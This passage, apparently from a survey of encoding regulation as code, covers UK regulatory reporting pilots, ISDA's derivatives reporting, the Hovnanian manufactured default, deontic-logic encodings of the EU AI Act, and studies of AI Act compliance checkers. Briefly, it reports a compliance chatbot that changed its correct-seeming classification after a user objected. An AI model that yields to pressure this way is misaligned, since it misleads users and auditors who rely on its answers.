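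Policy changes can also require more than new code. In July 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the market as a whole does not. A program inside one bank can't check the market-wide share, so the regulator has to add up the figures from all lenders.

### What the 2020 assessment concluded

After a second pilot in 2019, the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* (January 2020) considered whether the idea was worth the money. It assumed that the regulator would write the code and a new central body would produce the reports. A large bank's yearly spending on mortgage reporting would then fall by a third, from £1.14 million to £760,000. But the bank would also pay about £361,000 towards the central body, which would reduce the saving to 2%. After ten years it would not have recovered its set-up costs.

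Interpreting the rules was a fairly small part of the cost. The shared code would cut that part from £170,000 to £60,000, but the bank would still spend over £300,000 on collecting and checking its data. The business case was stronger if the project reused existing data standards, which would let a bank recover its investment by the third year, or if it covered three areas of reporting, which would let a bank do so by the seventh. The estimates came from small surveys and left out the regulators' costs.

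The team also found no existing tool for writing rules as code that met all its requirements. Publishing JavaScript would tie every firm to one language, and other tools were proprietary or had few users. Ideally, a lawyer or compliance officer could also confirm that the code matched the legal text, a check that a machine can't do.

The assessment recommended further work, but regulators turned to data standards first. The FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting review phase 1 and 2* summarises outside advice to keep monitoring the available tools before choosing one. According to the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* page, the third phase focuses on agreeing common definitions and data standards, with executable rules as an eventual aim.

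The pilots left open who is responsible if a bank misreports because the regulator's code contains an error. At present each bank interprets the rules at its own risk, but a bank running the regulator's code would be following official instructions. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 2* page announced a joint review of the legal implications. Writing the code and the legal text together would help, because regulators could correct mismatches before the rule became law.

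### The case against a single reading

Micheler and Whaley (2019), in *Regulatory Technology*, argue that writing such code involves policy choices, because replacing an ambiguous term with a precise one narrows the rule and can shift its meaning. In the mortgage example, whoever decides whether the fee counts also decides how much high-risk lending the rule allows. They worry that this power will go to whoever pays for the software, such as large banks and technology companies. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a feature was technically necessary or just suited the company that funded it.

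Micheler and Whaley also value the fact that firms can often read a rule in several lawful ways, which leaves room for different business models. If all firms run the same code, they may become more alike and get into trouble at the same time. This is a serious objection to a single program for measuring risk, since banks that measure it identically may all sell the same assets in a crisis. It is a much weaker objection to a program that puts trades into a standard format. Micheler and Whaley accept that the rules for reporting individual items are already so detailed that automating them doesn't change their character.

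### One reading for the derivatives industry

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to pay its debts. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for firms that deal in derivatives, developed the Common Domain Model (CDM). This free data standard describes financial products, trades and the events in a trade's life, such as a payment or an early termination. In the second UK pilot, the team used the CDM to code four items from two derivatives reports and linked them to test files from banks.

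ISDA's own project, also called Digital Regulatory Reporting, went into use in 2022 with the rules of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). By October 2025, according to Mondo Visione, it also covered rules in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and the UK. ISDA's *Market Transformation* (2026) reports that it covered nine sets of rules in May 2026, with nearly 25 entities using or testing the code. ISDA has committed to supporting 14 sets in nine jurisdictions, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026).

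For each set of rules, an industry committee reviews and agrees on an interpretation, which ISDA (2023) calls a "golden-source interpretation". Programmers then use the CDM to turn that interpretation into code. Firms can build their reporting systems on the code or, as ISDA (2022) suggests, compare it with their own interpretation.

The committee's reading is unofficial, since ISDA represents the industry. A bank that uses the code is still responsible for its reports, so ISDA promises only a lower risk of penalties. A regulator might hesitate to fine one bank for a reading that much of the market shares, but it could still decide that the reading is wrong.

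A shared reading makes reports consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Suppose two banks agree a trade by phone at 10:00 and enter it in their systems at 10:20. Both must report the time of the trade. If one reports 10:00 and the other 10:20, the regulator can see the mismatch. But if both use shared code that reports 10:20 when the regulator meant 10:00, the regulator can't find the error by comparing the reports.

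Better documentation would make such choices easier to find. Srinivasan (2026), in *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*, describes an ISDA AI agent that links coding decisions to the legal requirements and industry discussions behind them. ISDA is also developing agents that turn rule changes into code, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026). Faster coding won't make the rules clearer. Clancy (2025), in *Derivatives industry blasts EU reporting framework*, reports complaints at an event held by the EU's markets regulator about duplicate and ambiguous requirements.

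### Operational and non-operational clauses

The trades behind these reports are contracts, and most privately negotiated ones use ISDA's standard Master Agreement. In 2016 Christopher Clack, a computer scientist at University College London, and two colleagues at Barclays distinguished the parts of a financial contract that a program could carry out from the rest. ISDA and the law firm Linklaters applied the distinction to derivatives the following year. An operational clause requires a definite action at a certain time or after a certain event, such as paying €2 million on Monday. A non-operational clause concerns the wider legal relationship, such as which country's courts hear disputes or whether a party must act in good faith.

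The distinction helps an encoder decide where to start, but the two kinds of clause depend on each other. The Master Agreement's provision on missed payments looks operational. In the 2002 version, a missed payment becomes an "event of default" if the party still hasn't paid by the first local business day after the other party gives notice of the failure. For a late payment i, a program can check this at the close of each business day with the SINCE operator, counting in business days:

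Default(i) = ¬Paid(i) SINCE≥1 Notice(i)

Suppose a bank owes a fund €2 million on Monday. The payment is in default if the fund gave notice at least one business day ago and the money has not arrived since.

| Day | What happens | Default at close of business? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The bank doesn't pay | No, because the fund has not given notice |
| Tuesday | The fund gives notice | No, because the grace period is running |
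| Wednesday | The bank still doesn't pay | Yes |
| Thursday | The bank pays | No |

A careful encoder can include the detailed rules on how and when notice of a missed payment takes effect. Under the standard 2002 text, a party can't give this notice by email, so a program that detects the missed payment on Monday and emails the bank has not started the grace period. If the fund delivers its notice after the close of business on Tuesday, the notice counts as given on Wednesday. The bank then has until the end of Thursday to pay, so if it pays that day there is no default.

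The "No" on Thursday depends on an interpretation of the Agreement. The fund may end the trades only while the default is "continuing", a word the Agreement doesn't define. The formula treats the default as over once the overdue payment is made.

Once the default exists, the fund has to use judgement. It can end the trades but doesn't have to, and it might prefer to wait if the bank made a clerical error. A program that ended them automatically would take that choice away. If the fund does end them, it has to work out what they were worth, acting in good faith and using commercially reasonable procedures. It can ask other dealers for prices in a calm market, but there may be no dealers to ask in a crisis.

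Courts have also disagreed about when payments are due. Another clause suspends a party's duty to pay while the other party is in default, and some firms relied on it to stop paying Lehman Brothers after it collapsed in 2008. A New York bankruptcy judge ruled in 2009 that one of them, Metavante, could not keep withholding payment. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal held that the suspension could last indefinitely. The New York ruling relied partly on US bankruptcy law, so someone encoding the contract from its text alone could not have predicted the difference.

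### A contract written as a program

Some researchers write the whole contract in a formal language. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) describes one such language, Stipula, which Crafa developed with Cosimo Laneve and Giovanni Sartor. A Stipula contract is always in some state, such as "to pay" or "paid". A party is permitted to take an action if the program accepts it in the current state, and prohibited if the program does not. An obligation becomes a check at a deadline, with a penalty if the party has not performed.

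In one of Crafa's examples, a magazine subscription, the buyer pays a deposit, which the program holds, and then has one month to pay the first annual fee. If the contract is still in the "to pay" state when the month ends, the program sends the deposit to the publisher and ends the contract. In an ordinary contract, giving up the deposit would be a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only because someone has breached another duty. In Stipula the buyer can't breach this second duty, because the program already has the money.

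The program waits one year after each payment, then gives the buyer another month to pay. Because it counts from the day of the payment and not from a fixed renewal date, a buyer who always pays on the last day pays every 13 months, or 12 times in 13 years. If the magazine keeps arriving during the unpaid months, the buyer gets one of those years free. A publisher who had agreed in words to "an annual fee with a month's grace" would probably object.

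The program also can't detect whether the magazine arrived. Stipula lets the parties add an authority, a trusted third party that reports what the software can't observe. In another example, a customer pays in advance to try out a digital product. The customer must not publish the results during the trial, and the seller must answer questions within ten hours. If the price is €200, the authority receives a €20 fee and can award the remaining €180 to one side if the other breaks these terms. Crafa would handle good faith and diligent care in the same way, in effect treating each as an uninterpreted predicate that a named person decides. But the code only lets the authority award the full €180 to one side or the other, while a court could divide the money.

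Some blockchain users would go further and treat the code as the entire agreement, so that the parties are taken to have accepted whatever the program allows. Crafa points to the attack on TheDAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. An attacker exploited a flaw in the code to take money from the fund. Although the program had allowed the theft, most Ethereum users accepted a change to the blockchain that undid it.

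### Hovnanian: a default by agreement

Two years later, derivatives traders had a similar dispute about a definition in ordinary legal English. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company suffers a "credit event". One such event is a failure to pay, which the standard contract defined almost mechanically:

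FailureToPay = (amount due ≥ $1 million) ∧ (still unpaid when the grace period ends)

GSO Capital Partners, part of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps on Hovnanian Enterprises, a heavily indebted New Jersey housebuilder. The swaps would pay out only if Hovnanian defaulted before they expired, but Hovnanian could still pay its debts. At the end of 2017 the two companies agreed that GSO would refinance some of Hovnanian's debt on cheap terms, including a $132.5 million loan at 5% to replace notes that paid 7%. In return, Hovnanian would deliberately miss an interest payment.

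They designed the default to fit the definition. A Hovnanian subsidiary bought $26 million of the group's own notes, which paid 8% a year in two instalments. Each instalment came to:

$26 million × 8% ÷ 2 = $1.04 million

On $24 million of notes, the missed interest would have been $960,000, too little to count. The only creditor that would go unpaid was Hovnanian's own subsidiary.

GSO also needed the swaps to pay out a large amount. After a credit event, an auction sets a price for the company's debt, and sellers of protection pay the difference between that price and the face value. If the auction price were 40 cents on the dollar, someone who had sold $10 million of protection would owe $6 million. The cheapest eligible debt largely determines the auction price. As part of the refinancing, Hovnanian issued about $90 million of new notes that paid only 5% and did not mature until 2040,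 so investors would value them far below face value.

Solus Alternative Asset Management, a hedge fund that had sold protection on Hovnanian, sued both companies in a New York federal court in January 2018, alleging market manipulation. The judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, because money could compensate Solus if it won. She did not decide whether the deal was lawful. In April the CFTC warned that manufactured credit events may constitute market manipulation.

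Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May, which started a 30-day grace period. At the end of the month GSO and Solus settled, and Hovnanian paid the interest just before the period ran out. There was therefore no credit event, and no court ruled on the scheme.

The case for GSO was that professional investors had agreed to a clear definition and that Hovnanian had obtained cheap finance. Protection sellers could answer that they had priced the risk of Hovnanian running out of money, not the risk of someone paying it to default. The wording supports GSO, but a market in credit protection is of little use if buyers can arrange the defaults they have insured against.

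ISDA changed the definition in July 2019. A missed payment no longer counts if it neither results from nor leads to a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition:

FailureToPay = (amount due ≥ $1 million) ∧ (still unpaid when the grace period ends) ∧ CreditDeterioration

The new condition excludes deals like Hovnanian's, because the company had the money and was no worse off for failing to pay its own subsidiary. But CreditDeterioration is an uninterpreted predicate, meaning the code doesn't define when it is true. Before the change, a committee of dealers and investors already decided whether credit events had occurred, and for a missed payment it could often rely on payment records. Now it may also have to judge why the company missed the payment and what followed.

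ISDA changed its definition of default to stop manufactured defaults, but the change also made genuine defaults somewhat less certain to trigger a payout. Suppose a company with plenty of cash skips an interest payment to force its lenders to renegotiate. Financial weakness did not cause the missed payment, and whether the missed payment weakens the company depends on how lenders and rating agencies react. Protection sellers can therefore dispute a payout that the old definition would clearly have required.

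### Why derivatives were easier to encode

Derivatives traders already had machine-readable data. The UK viability assessment found that existing open standards nearly met its requirements for derivatives, but those for mortgages were often tied to commercial products or not detailed enough. The pilot team built its own mortgage model in six weeks and reduced the 860 definitions in ten reports to 160, but no firm had used the model for real reporting. Accounting data looked harder still, because some terms could not be translated unambiguously and staff often adjusted totals by hand.

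The industry also had a strong financial reason to share the work. In the same assessment, the four firms surveyed spent an average of £7.1 million a year on derivatives reporting, about six times the figure for mortgages, and reported to an average of seven jurisdictions. The industry still has trouble getting all firms to use the same tools. *JP Morgan retools Isda's CDM for an AI world* (Jheeta, 2026) notes that the CDM runs on a niche programming language and that new contributions from JP Morgan could help more firms adopt the CDM.

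With standard contracts, an encoder who gets the missed-payment clause right can reuse the work for every contract that keeps the standard wording. Standardization also let ISDA update existing swaps after Hovnanian by publishing an amendment that each firm signed once, instead of having each pair of parties renegotiate.

Finally, many of the firms that have to agree on what a clause means are buyers in some trades and sellers in others. They often don't know in advance which side they will be on when the clause matters, so they have a reason to choose a fair reading. GSO and Solus knew which side they were on, and the shared definition didn't prevent their dispute. A hospital that encodes its duties to patients, or a company that encodes its duties to chatbot users, is always on the same side, and the patients or users rarely have a say in the reading it chooses.

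## The EU AI Act in deontic logic

The AI Act divides its duties among many parties, whereas a derivatives contract usually binds two. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must ensure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. An importer must verify this before placing the system on the EU market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has duties of its own. These duties do not apply yet, but researchers have begun to encode them. Some of the duties arise only after someone has broken another duty, a dependence that the formula for Article 50(1) did not have to express.

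In the analysis that matched the Act's "shall" and "may" to logical operators, Lawniczak and the logician Christoph Benzmüller also list features that need more than basic deontic logic. Besides exceptions and vague wording, they found these:

| What the logic must express | Example in the Act | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that follow a breach | A provider must correct a system that does not conform (Article 20) | Conditional deontic logic |
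| Who is bound | Providers must have a quality management system (Article 16) | Logic of agency |
| What someone believes | A provider "considers" that its system does not conform (Article 20) | Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief |
| When a duty applies | Importers must verify conformity before placing a system on the market (Article 23) | Temporal logic |

One sentence can need several of these at once. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a system that it considers, or has "reason to consider", not in conformity. If a provider sold a defective system but had no reason to suspect the defect, it has broken Article 16 but has no duty yet under Article 20. An operator for belief covers only "considers", because a provider that ignores a hundred complaints may believe that its system is fine and still have reason to think otherwise.

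### A contradiction from four sentences

Even without belief, the duty to correct a system is hard to express. It is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and in 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties cause trouble for standard deontic logic. Let c mean that the system conformed when it went on the market, and a that the provider takes corrective action. Following Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak and Benzmüller arrange the case in four sentences, which in symbols become:

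1. O c (the system ought to conform)
2. ¬c → O a (if it does not conform, the provider ought to take corrective action)
3. O (c → ¬a) (it ought to be that, if the system conforms, the provider takes no corrective action)
4. ¬c (the system does not conform)

Sentences 1 and 2 simplify Articles 16 and 20, and sentence 4 is the fact of the case. Sentence 3 is a premise that the Act does not contain. Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not". "Need not" fits the Act better, because Article 20 does not forbid a provider from improving a system that already conforms.

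Two rules of standard deontic logic produce the contradiction. One is that if p and "p implies q" are both obligatory, then so is q. The other is that p and ¬p can't both be obligatory.

- Sentences 1 and 3 give O ¬a, so the provider ought not to take corrective action.
- Sentences 2 and 4 give O a, so the provider ought to take it.

Dropping the added premise removes the contradiction, but the result is still strange. Sentence 1 means that the system conforms in every ideal alternative. Sentences 2 and 4 imply that the provider takes corrective action in all of them, so in an ideal world the provider would sell a conforming system and then correct it.

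Writing sentence 2 with the operator in front, as O (¬c → a), doesn't help either. The system conforms in every ideal alternative, so any statement that begins "if it does not conform" is trivially true there. O (¬c → the provider hides the defect) would be true for the same reason.

### Obligations that depend on the situation

A conditional obligation operator solves the problem by putting the condition inside the obligation. O(a | ¬c) means that a is obligatory given that the system does not conform. Lawniczak and Benzmüller use a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which what is obligatory depends on the context, meaning the set of situations under consideration. This case has four:

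| Situation | Did the system conform when sold? | Does the provider take corrective action? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

When all four are open, the provider ought to bring about A. Once it has sold a non-conforming system, only C and D remain, and it ought to bring about C. In Carmo and Jones's logic, an obligation carries over from a wider context to a narrower one only if the provider can still fulfil it there. The provider can no longer bring about A, so that obligation doesn't carry over and doesn't conflict with the obligation to bring about C, even with the added premise.

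The logic also records the original failure by distinguishing ideal obligations, which depend on everything the provider could have done, from actual obligations, which depend on what it can still do. An auditor can therefore conclude that the provider ought to have sold a conforming system and now ought to correct the one it sold.

### What the proof assistant proved

Lawniczak tested both logics in Isabelle/HOL for a Bamberg master's thesis, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025). Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Its tool Sledgehammer searches for proofs, and another tool, Nitpick, searches for a small imaginary case in which all the formulas hold, which shows that they are consistent, or one in which a claim fails. Higher-order logic, the "HOL" in the name, is expressive enough to define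 the operators of other logics, so Lawniczak could run the same formulas under both logics by changing which definitions the file imported.

The thesis used the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and tested the duty to inform the authorities about a system that did not conform. Under standard deontic logic, Sledgehammer proved both that someone had to inform the authorities and that nobody was allowed to. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also proved that the system was obliged to "kill everyone", a claim Lawniczak had added as a test. Under Carmo and Jones's logic, Nitpick confirmed that the formulas were consistent, and Sledgehammer proved only the duty to inform.

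However, this test did not use the conditional operator as intended. The file defines every obligation as holding given anything at all, so the breach appears outside the operator, as in sentence 2, and never inside it, as in O(inform | ¬conform). The contradiction disappears because Carmo and Jones's logic combines obligations only if they can be fulfilled together. An encoder who wants the duty to depend on the breach still has to write the breach inside the operator.

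Isabelle also handled some of the Act's prohibitions correctly. Lawniczak described a system that uses subliminal techniques, aims to distort behaviour and causes physical harm, and Sledgehammer proved that the formulas prohibited it. When the aim was removed, Nitpick found a counterexample to the prohibition. That result was correct for the formula, but the final Article 5 also covers systems that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, so the formula now needs another "or".

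The form of the file's conclusion, O Prohibited(x), is also a problem. The formula means that system x ought to be prohibited, but it doesn't forbid anyone to sell or use x, so a company could do either without violating any formula.

The proposal allowed police to use real-time face recognition and similar systems in public places only where "strictly necessary" for certain aims. Lawniczak wrote one rule that prohibits unnecessary uses and another that treats necessary uses as high-risk. Isabelle derived the right conclusion in each case, but whoever encodes the law has to list every exception, and someone has to enter whether a use is strictly necessary.

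### Who has to see to it

Article 8 says that high-risk systems "shall comply" but doesn't say who has to make them comply. The formula O c has the same gap, because it is satisfied whoever makes the system conform. To bind the provider, an encoder can use the logic of "seeing to it that", usually shortened to STIT. In this logic, [i] φ means that agent i sees to it that φ, which is true when i's choice guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. The provider's duty becomes:

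O [provider] c

The guarantee matters when a result depends on more than one party. For example, people might be able to oversee a system only if the provider builds in a stop function and the deployer assigns a trained person to use it.

| | Deployer assigns a trained person | Deployer assigns nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider builds a stop function** | Overseen | Not overseen |
| **Provider builds none** | Not overseen | Not overseen |

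The Act divides human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires a design that people *can* effectively oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people. Neither party alone can see to it that the system is overseen, because the deployer may assign nobody and the system may lack a stop function. O [provider] Overseen would therefore demand something that no provider can guarantee, so an encoder should write one duty for each party.

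One party's failure can also create a duty for another. Under Article 36, if a notified body (an organisation that assesses whether systems conform) no longer meets the requirements for its role, the authority that designated it has to investigate. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that this duty to investigate may not follow from a breach. If a body only had to meet the requirements before its designation, it breaks no duty by failing to meet them later. The encoder has to decide whether the requirements continue to apply.

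The experiments ran into trouble with agency. In Isabelle, Lawniczak built a version of STIT logic with time and obligations. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms, but Nitpick could not confirm that they were consistent because it searches for finite models. In this logic, every moment has a later one and time never loops back, so any model needs infinitely many moments. This makes Nitpick much less useful for checking an encoding of the Act, though it doesn't show that the logic is wrong.

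Lawniczak then added agents to Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. Giving each type of agent its own obligation operator worked for duties that follow a breach, but it could not limit a duty to, for example, the provider of a particular system. A single operator that takes the agent as an argument could do this, but it had trouble with breaches. Nitpick found models with only one possible world, in which every obligation is already fulfilled and so no breach can occur. The experiments did not cover belief, time limits or vague terms, and nobody has yet shown that one logic can handle all the Act's features together.

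### Extracting duties automatically

Writing formulas by hand is also slow, so researchers at the University of Bologna have tried to automate the first step, finding the duties. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) applies their method to the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A program first collects every sentence with a word such as "shall" or "must". Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, then removes those that impose no duty, such as definitions. It breaks each remaining duty into parts, including who is bound, what they must do, who benefits and under what conditions the duty applies. A program then links the results in a searchable graph.

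Two legal experts reviewed each sentence in a random sample of 30 from each law. The researchers counted any disagreement between the experts as an error by the model.

| Task | AI Act | Digital Services Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising duties | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Identifying who is bound | over 99% | 95% | 74% |
| Identifying what they must do | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Identifying conditions and exceptions | 89% | 74% | 45% |

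The method probably did best on the AI Act because the researchers had written its instructions and examples for that law. The samples were small, so the true figure for conditions in the GDPR could be between 29% and 62%. Mistakes in conditions can be serious. For example, a program that extracted Article 50(1) without "unless this is obvious" would require a notice in every conversation. The method also leaves out time limits and the duties that follow a breach, so an encoder would have to add both by hand.

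Errors can also build up from one step to the next. If the model mistakes a definition for a duty, the next step still looks for someone bound by it. *Approaching the AI Act... with AI* (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up on the AI Act alone, in which the model classified 603 of 729 candidate sentences as duties. The words "shall not apply" appear 12 times among the actions these duties supposedly require, although those words normally remove a duty, as in Article 50(1).

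When a sentence doesn't name the party it binds, both models and people have to infer it. Under Article 14, oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks". Dal Pont and colleagues infer that the deployer is responsible. But Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that the system meets Article 14 and the other requirements in that part of the Act, so the deployer can't be the only party bound. The Bologna team asked the model to mark whether each answer came from the sentence, the surrounding text, a cited provision or its own background knowledge. A lawyer can use these labels to decide which answers to check first.

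In the follow-up, five experts reviewed 60 sentences. The model recognised duties with 93% accuracy and identified who was bound and what they had to do with over 99% accuracy. Agreement among the experts looked poor on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.29 for recognising duties and −0.02 for identifying the required action. Galli and colleagues interpret the negative values as systematic disagreement.

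A less worrying explanation for the negative values is that when nearly every answer is marked correct, a couple of disagreements are enough to push alpha below zero. Suppose two experts review 30 answers. Both accept 28, and each rejects one that the other accepts. They agree 93% of the time, but alpha is −0.02. The negative values therefore don't show that the experts understood the law differently. The 0.29 is more informative because it suggests that lawyers may really disagree about which sentences impose a duty, and a better model wouldn't settle that disagreement.

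### From the Act to one system

Developers can't tell from a list of duties what to build. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool meant to turn the Act's duties into requirements for a particular system. A language model reads the documentation and proposes facts about the system, which a person can correct. An ordinary program uses these facts to decide the risk level, and the model then writes the requirements, each with references to the Act.

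The researchers ran the tool on a program that ranks résumés and another that outlines organs in medical scans. The tool generated 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics, none of them lawyers, rated a sample of 37 based on Articles 9 to 15. A majority rated all 37 as correct and complete, 35 as clear and 36 as specific to the system.

These results are good, but the experts only compared each requirement with the provisions it cited. They did not check whether the tool had cited the right provisions or missed any. The tool found values for only a handful of the 44 facts it looks for, and it never reads a system's code. It classified the medical program as high-risk. Three experts agreed, one thought the program was prohibited and one could not tell.

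The tool sometimes wrongly gave the priority "must" to provisions that are optional or apply only in some cases, such as testing in real-world conditions. One expert objected that this created "an obligation not stated". The tool had turned a permission, P φ, into an obligation, O φ. Experts also called some of these requirements generic, and the two they found unclear were about 300 and 350 words long.

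A second language model, acting as a judge, agreed with the experts' majority on correctness and completeness every time. But the majority rejected nothing on either point, so a program that approved everything would have done equally well. The test therefore can't show whether the judge would catch a bad requirement.

### What a correct form leaves open

A sound encoding can show that a set of duties is consistent, and it can state who owes what to whom and by when. Both help with a law that has hundreds of duties, but a consistency check can be very easy to pass. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) presents formulas for a system that looks for signs of mental illness in people's bank data, and links them to the Act's rules on data. An automated solver found the formulas consistent, but the example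 it produced to show this was a system that collected no data, used none and had no supervisor.

The researchers then described several violations, such as using data without consent, and the solver found each one impossible. This was inevitable because they had entered the duties as facts that always hold. The result shows that no violations occur if everyone obeys the rules. Their fairness rule requires a system to be fair only if it is "responsible", so an unfair system that isn't responsible satisfies the rule. The formulas also don't define "fair".

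Article 15 has the same problem with a different word. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an encoder can write as:

O [provider] AppropriateAccuracy(s)

The formula correctly identifies who has the duty, and a temporal operator can add that the duty lasts throughout the system's life. The formula doesn't help anyone decide whether 92% accuracy is enough, which under Article 8 depends partly on what the system is for. Someone encoding the duty could replace the predicate with a 95% accuracy threshold, but if 1% of scans show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is 99% accurate and would pass the check while missing every patient who has one.

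"Effectively overseen" in Article 14 is harder still, because it depends on what people can realistically do. Suppose a recruiter has to approve 400 of a system's decisions an hour. The log can show that the system had a stop function, that the recruiter was trained to use it, and that they approved each decision before it took effect. It can also show that they had nine seconds per applicant, but someone still has to decide whether a person can effectively oversee a system at that speed.

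## The EU AI Act as questionnaires, benchmarks and technical standards

Companies usually check whether they comply with the AI Act by answering an online questionnaire, running tests on a model or following a technical standard, rather than starting with a formula. Questionnaires rely on the company's own description of its system, whereas benchmarks test the model's behaviour. The only official standard so far covers how the company organises its work.

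### What applies now

Most of the Act already applies, but the duties on high-risk systems do not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models |
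| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions from the Omnibus, and marking of AI-generated content by systems that were already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

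The high-risk duties in areas such as hiring became law in 2024 and were due to apply from August 2026. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. According to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### Questionnaires

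A compliance questionnaire usually works like a decision tree. The user answers questions such as whether employers will use the system to select job applicants, and each answer determines the next question. The final result classifies the system as prohibited, high-risk or subject to lighter duties. The questionnaire leaves its legal terms as uninterpreted predicates, so the user, who may have no legal training, decides whether each one applies.

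In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) searched for these tools as a software developer might, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for customised chatbots. They found 45 and kept the 12 that were publicly accessible, reasonably popular, based on the final text of the Act and able to assess a system. Eight were questionnaires, including one from the European Commission. Two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as test results and documentation. The most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

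The researchers then invented six cases, one for each main branch of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited
- a provider of software that screens CVs, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a customer-service chatbot, which has transparency duties
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- a company that uses a spam filter, which carries minimal risk
- a model built only for research, which the Act does not cover

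They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The shortest reports averaged 46 words and the longest 1,023.

On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, meaning one of 213 words and phrases that linguists associate with uncertainty or conditions. The figure is between 13% and 23% in the scientific texts that linguists have annotated for hedging. The comparison is rough, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Legal duties often depend on conditions, so an accurate report needs some of these words. Matching words against a list also doesn't separate "may" meaning "is allowed to" from "may" meaning "might". The highest rate, 92%, came from a tool whose reports averaged about three sentences.

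The more serious problem is that the reports often didn't explain what the uncertainty depended on. One stated that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly" to the provider of a general-purpose model, but didn't explain how to find out whether they did. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the conclusion. Garg and colleagues' algorithm for hospital logs similarly returns only the conditions still to be checked.

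The reports stated duties more often than they explained how to fulfil them. Of 220 sentences with words like "must", "should" or "need", 52 gave the user a step to take. If statements of duties also count as useful guidance, the number rises to 187.

Coverage of the Act was uneven too.

| Provisions | Checkers that covered them, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) and high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
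| Transparency (Article 50) and classification of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | 9 each |
| Provider's list of duties (Article 16) | 6 |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | 5 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 each |
| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) and registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

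Only one of the eight questionnaires covered any of Articles 9 to 14, and none covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could therefore learn from a questionnaire that its CV-screening software is high-risk, but almost nothing about the requirements the software must meet. Tao and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of information required. A few questions can usually establish what a system is for, but finding out whether people can oversee it takes evidence about its design and use. Some of the tools are also presented only as a way to classify a system, so they may be working as intended.

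A few missing words can make even the classification wrong. One questionnaire asked whether the system performed "real-time biometric identification" and treated a "yes" as prohibited. The Act prohibits such identification only when it is remote, in publicly accessible places and for law enforcement, with exceptions. A company whose system recognises its own staff at a private entrance would have to answer falsely to avoid being classified as prohibited. Another questionnaire avoided the problem by including these conditions in its question.

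None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Only four of the eight questionnaires identified the user's role in their reports, although providers and deployers have different duties. Checkers also need updating when the law changes. For example, the AI literacy duty used to require companies to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since the Omnibus they only have to support the development of that understanding. A questionnaire with the old wording would overstate the duty.

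The chatbots covered more articles, because a user can ask them about anything, but their answers were less stable. One, a customised version of ChatGPT, was given the same prompt on two OpenAI models. On GPT-4o it wrongly classified a system as prohibited, and on GPT-5 it correctly classified the system as high-risk. In another conversation, a chatbot called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a company that wants to avoid a burdensome classification could object to a correct answer in the same way. These single examples don't show how often answers change, but they do mean that a saved answer is weak evidence unless the company also keeps the whole conversation and the name of the model.

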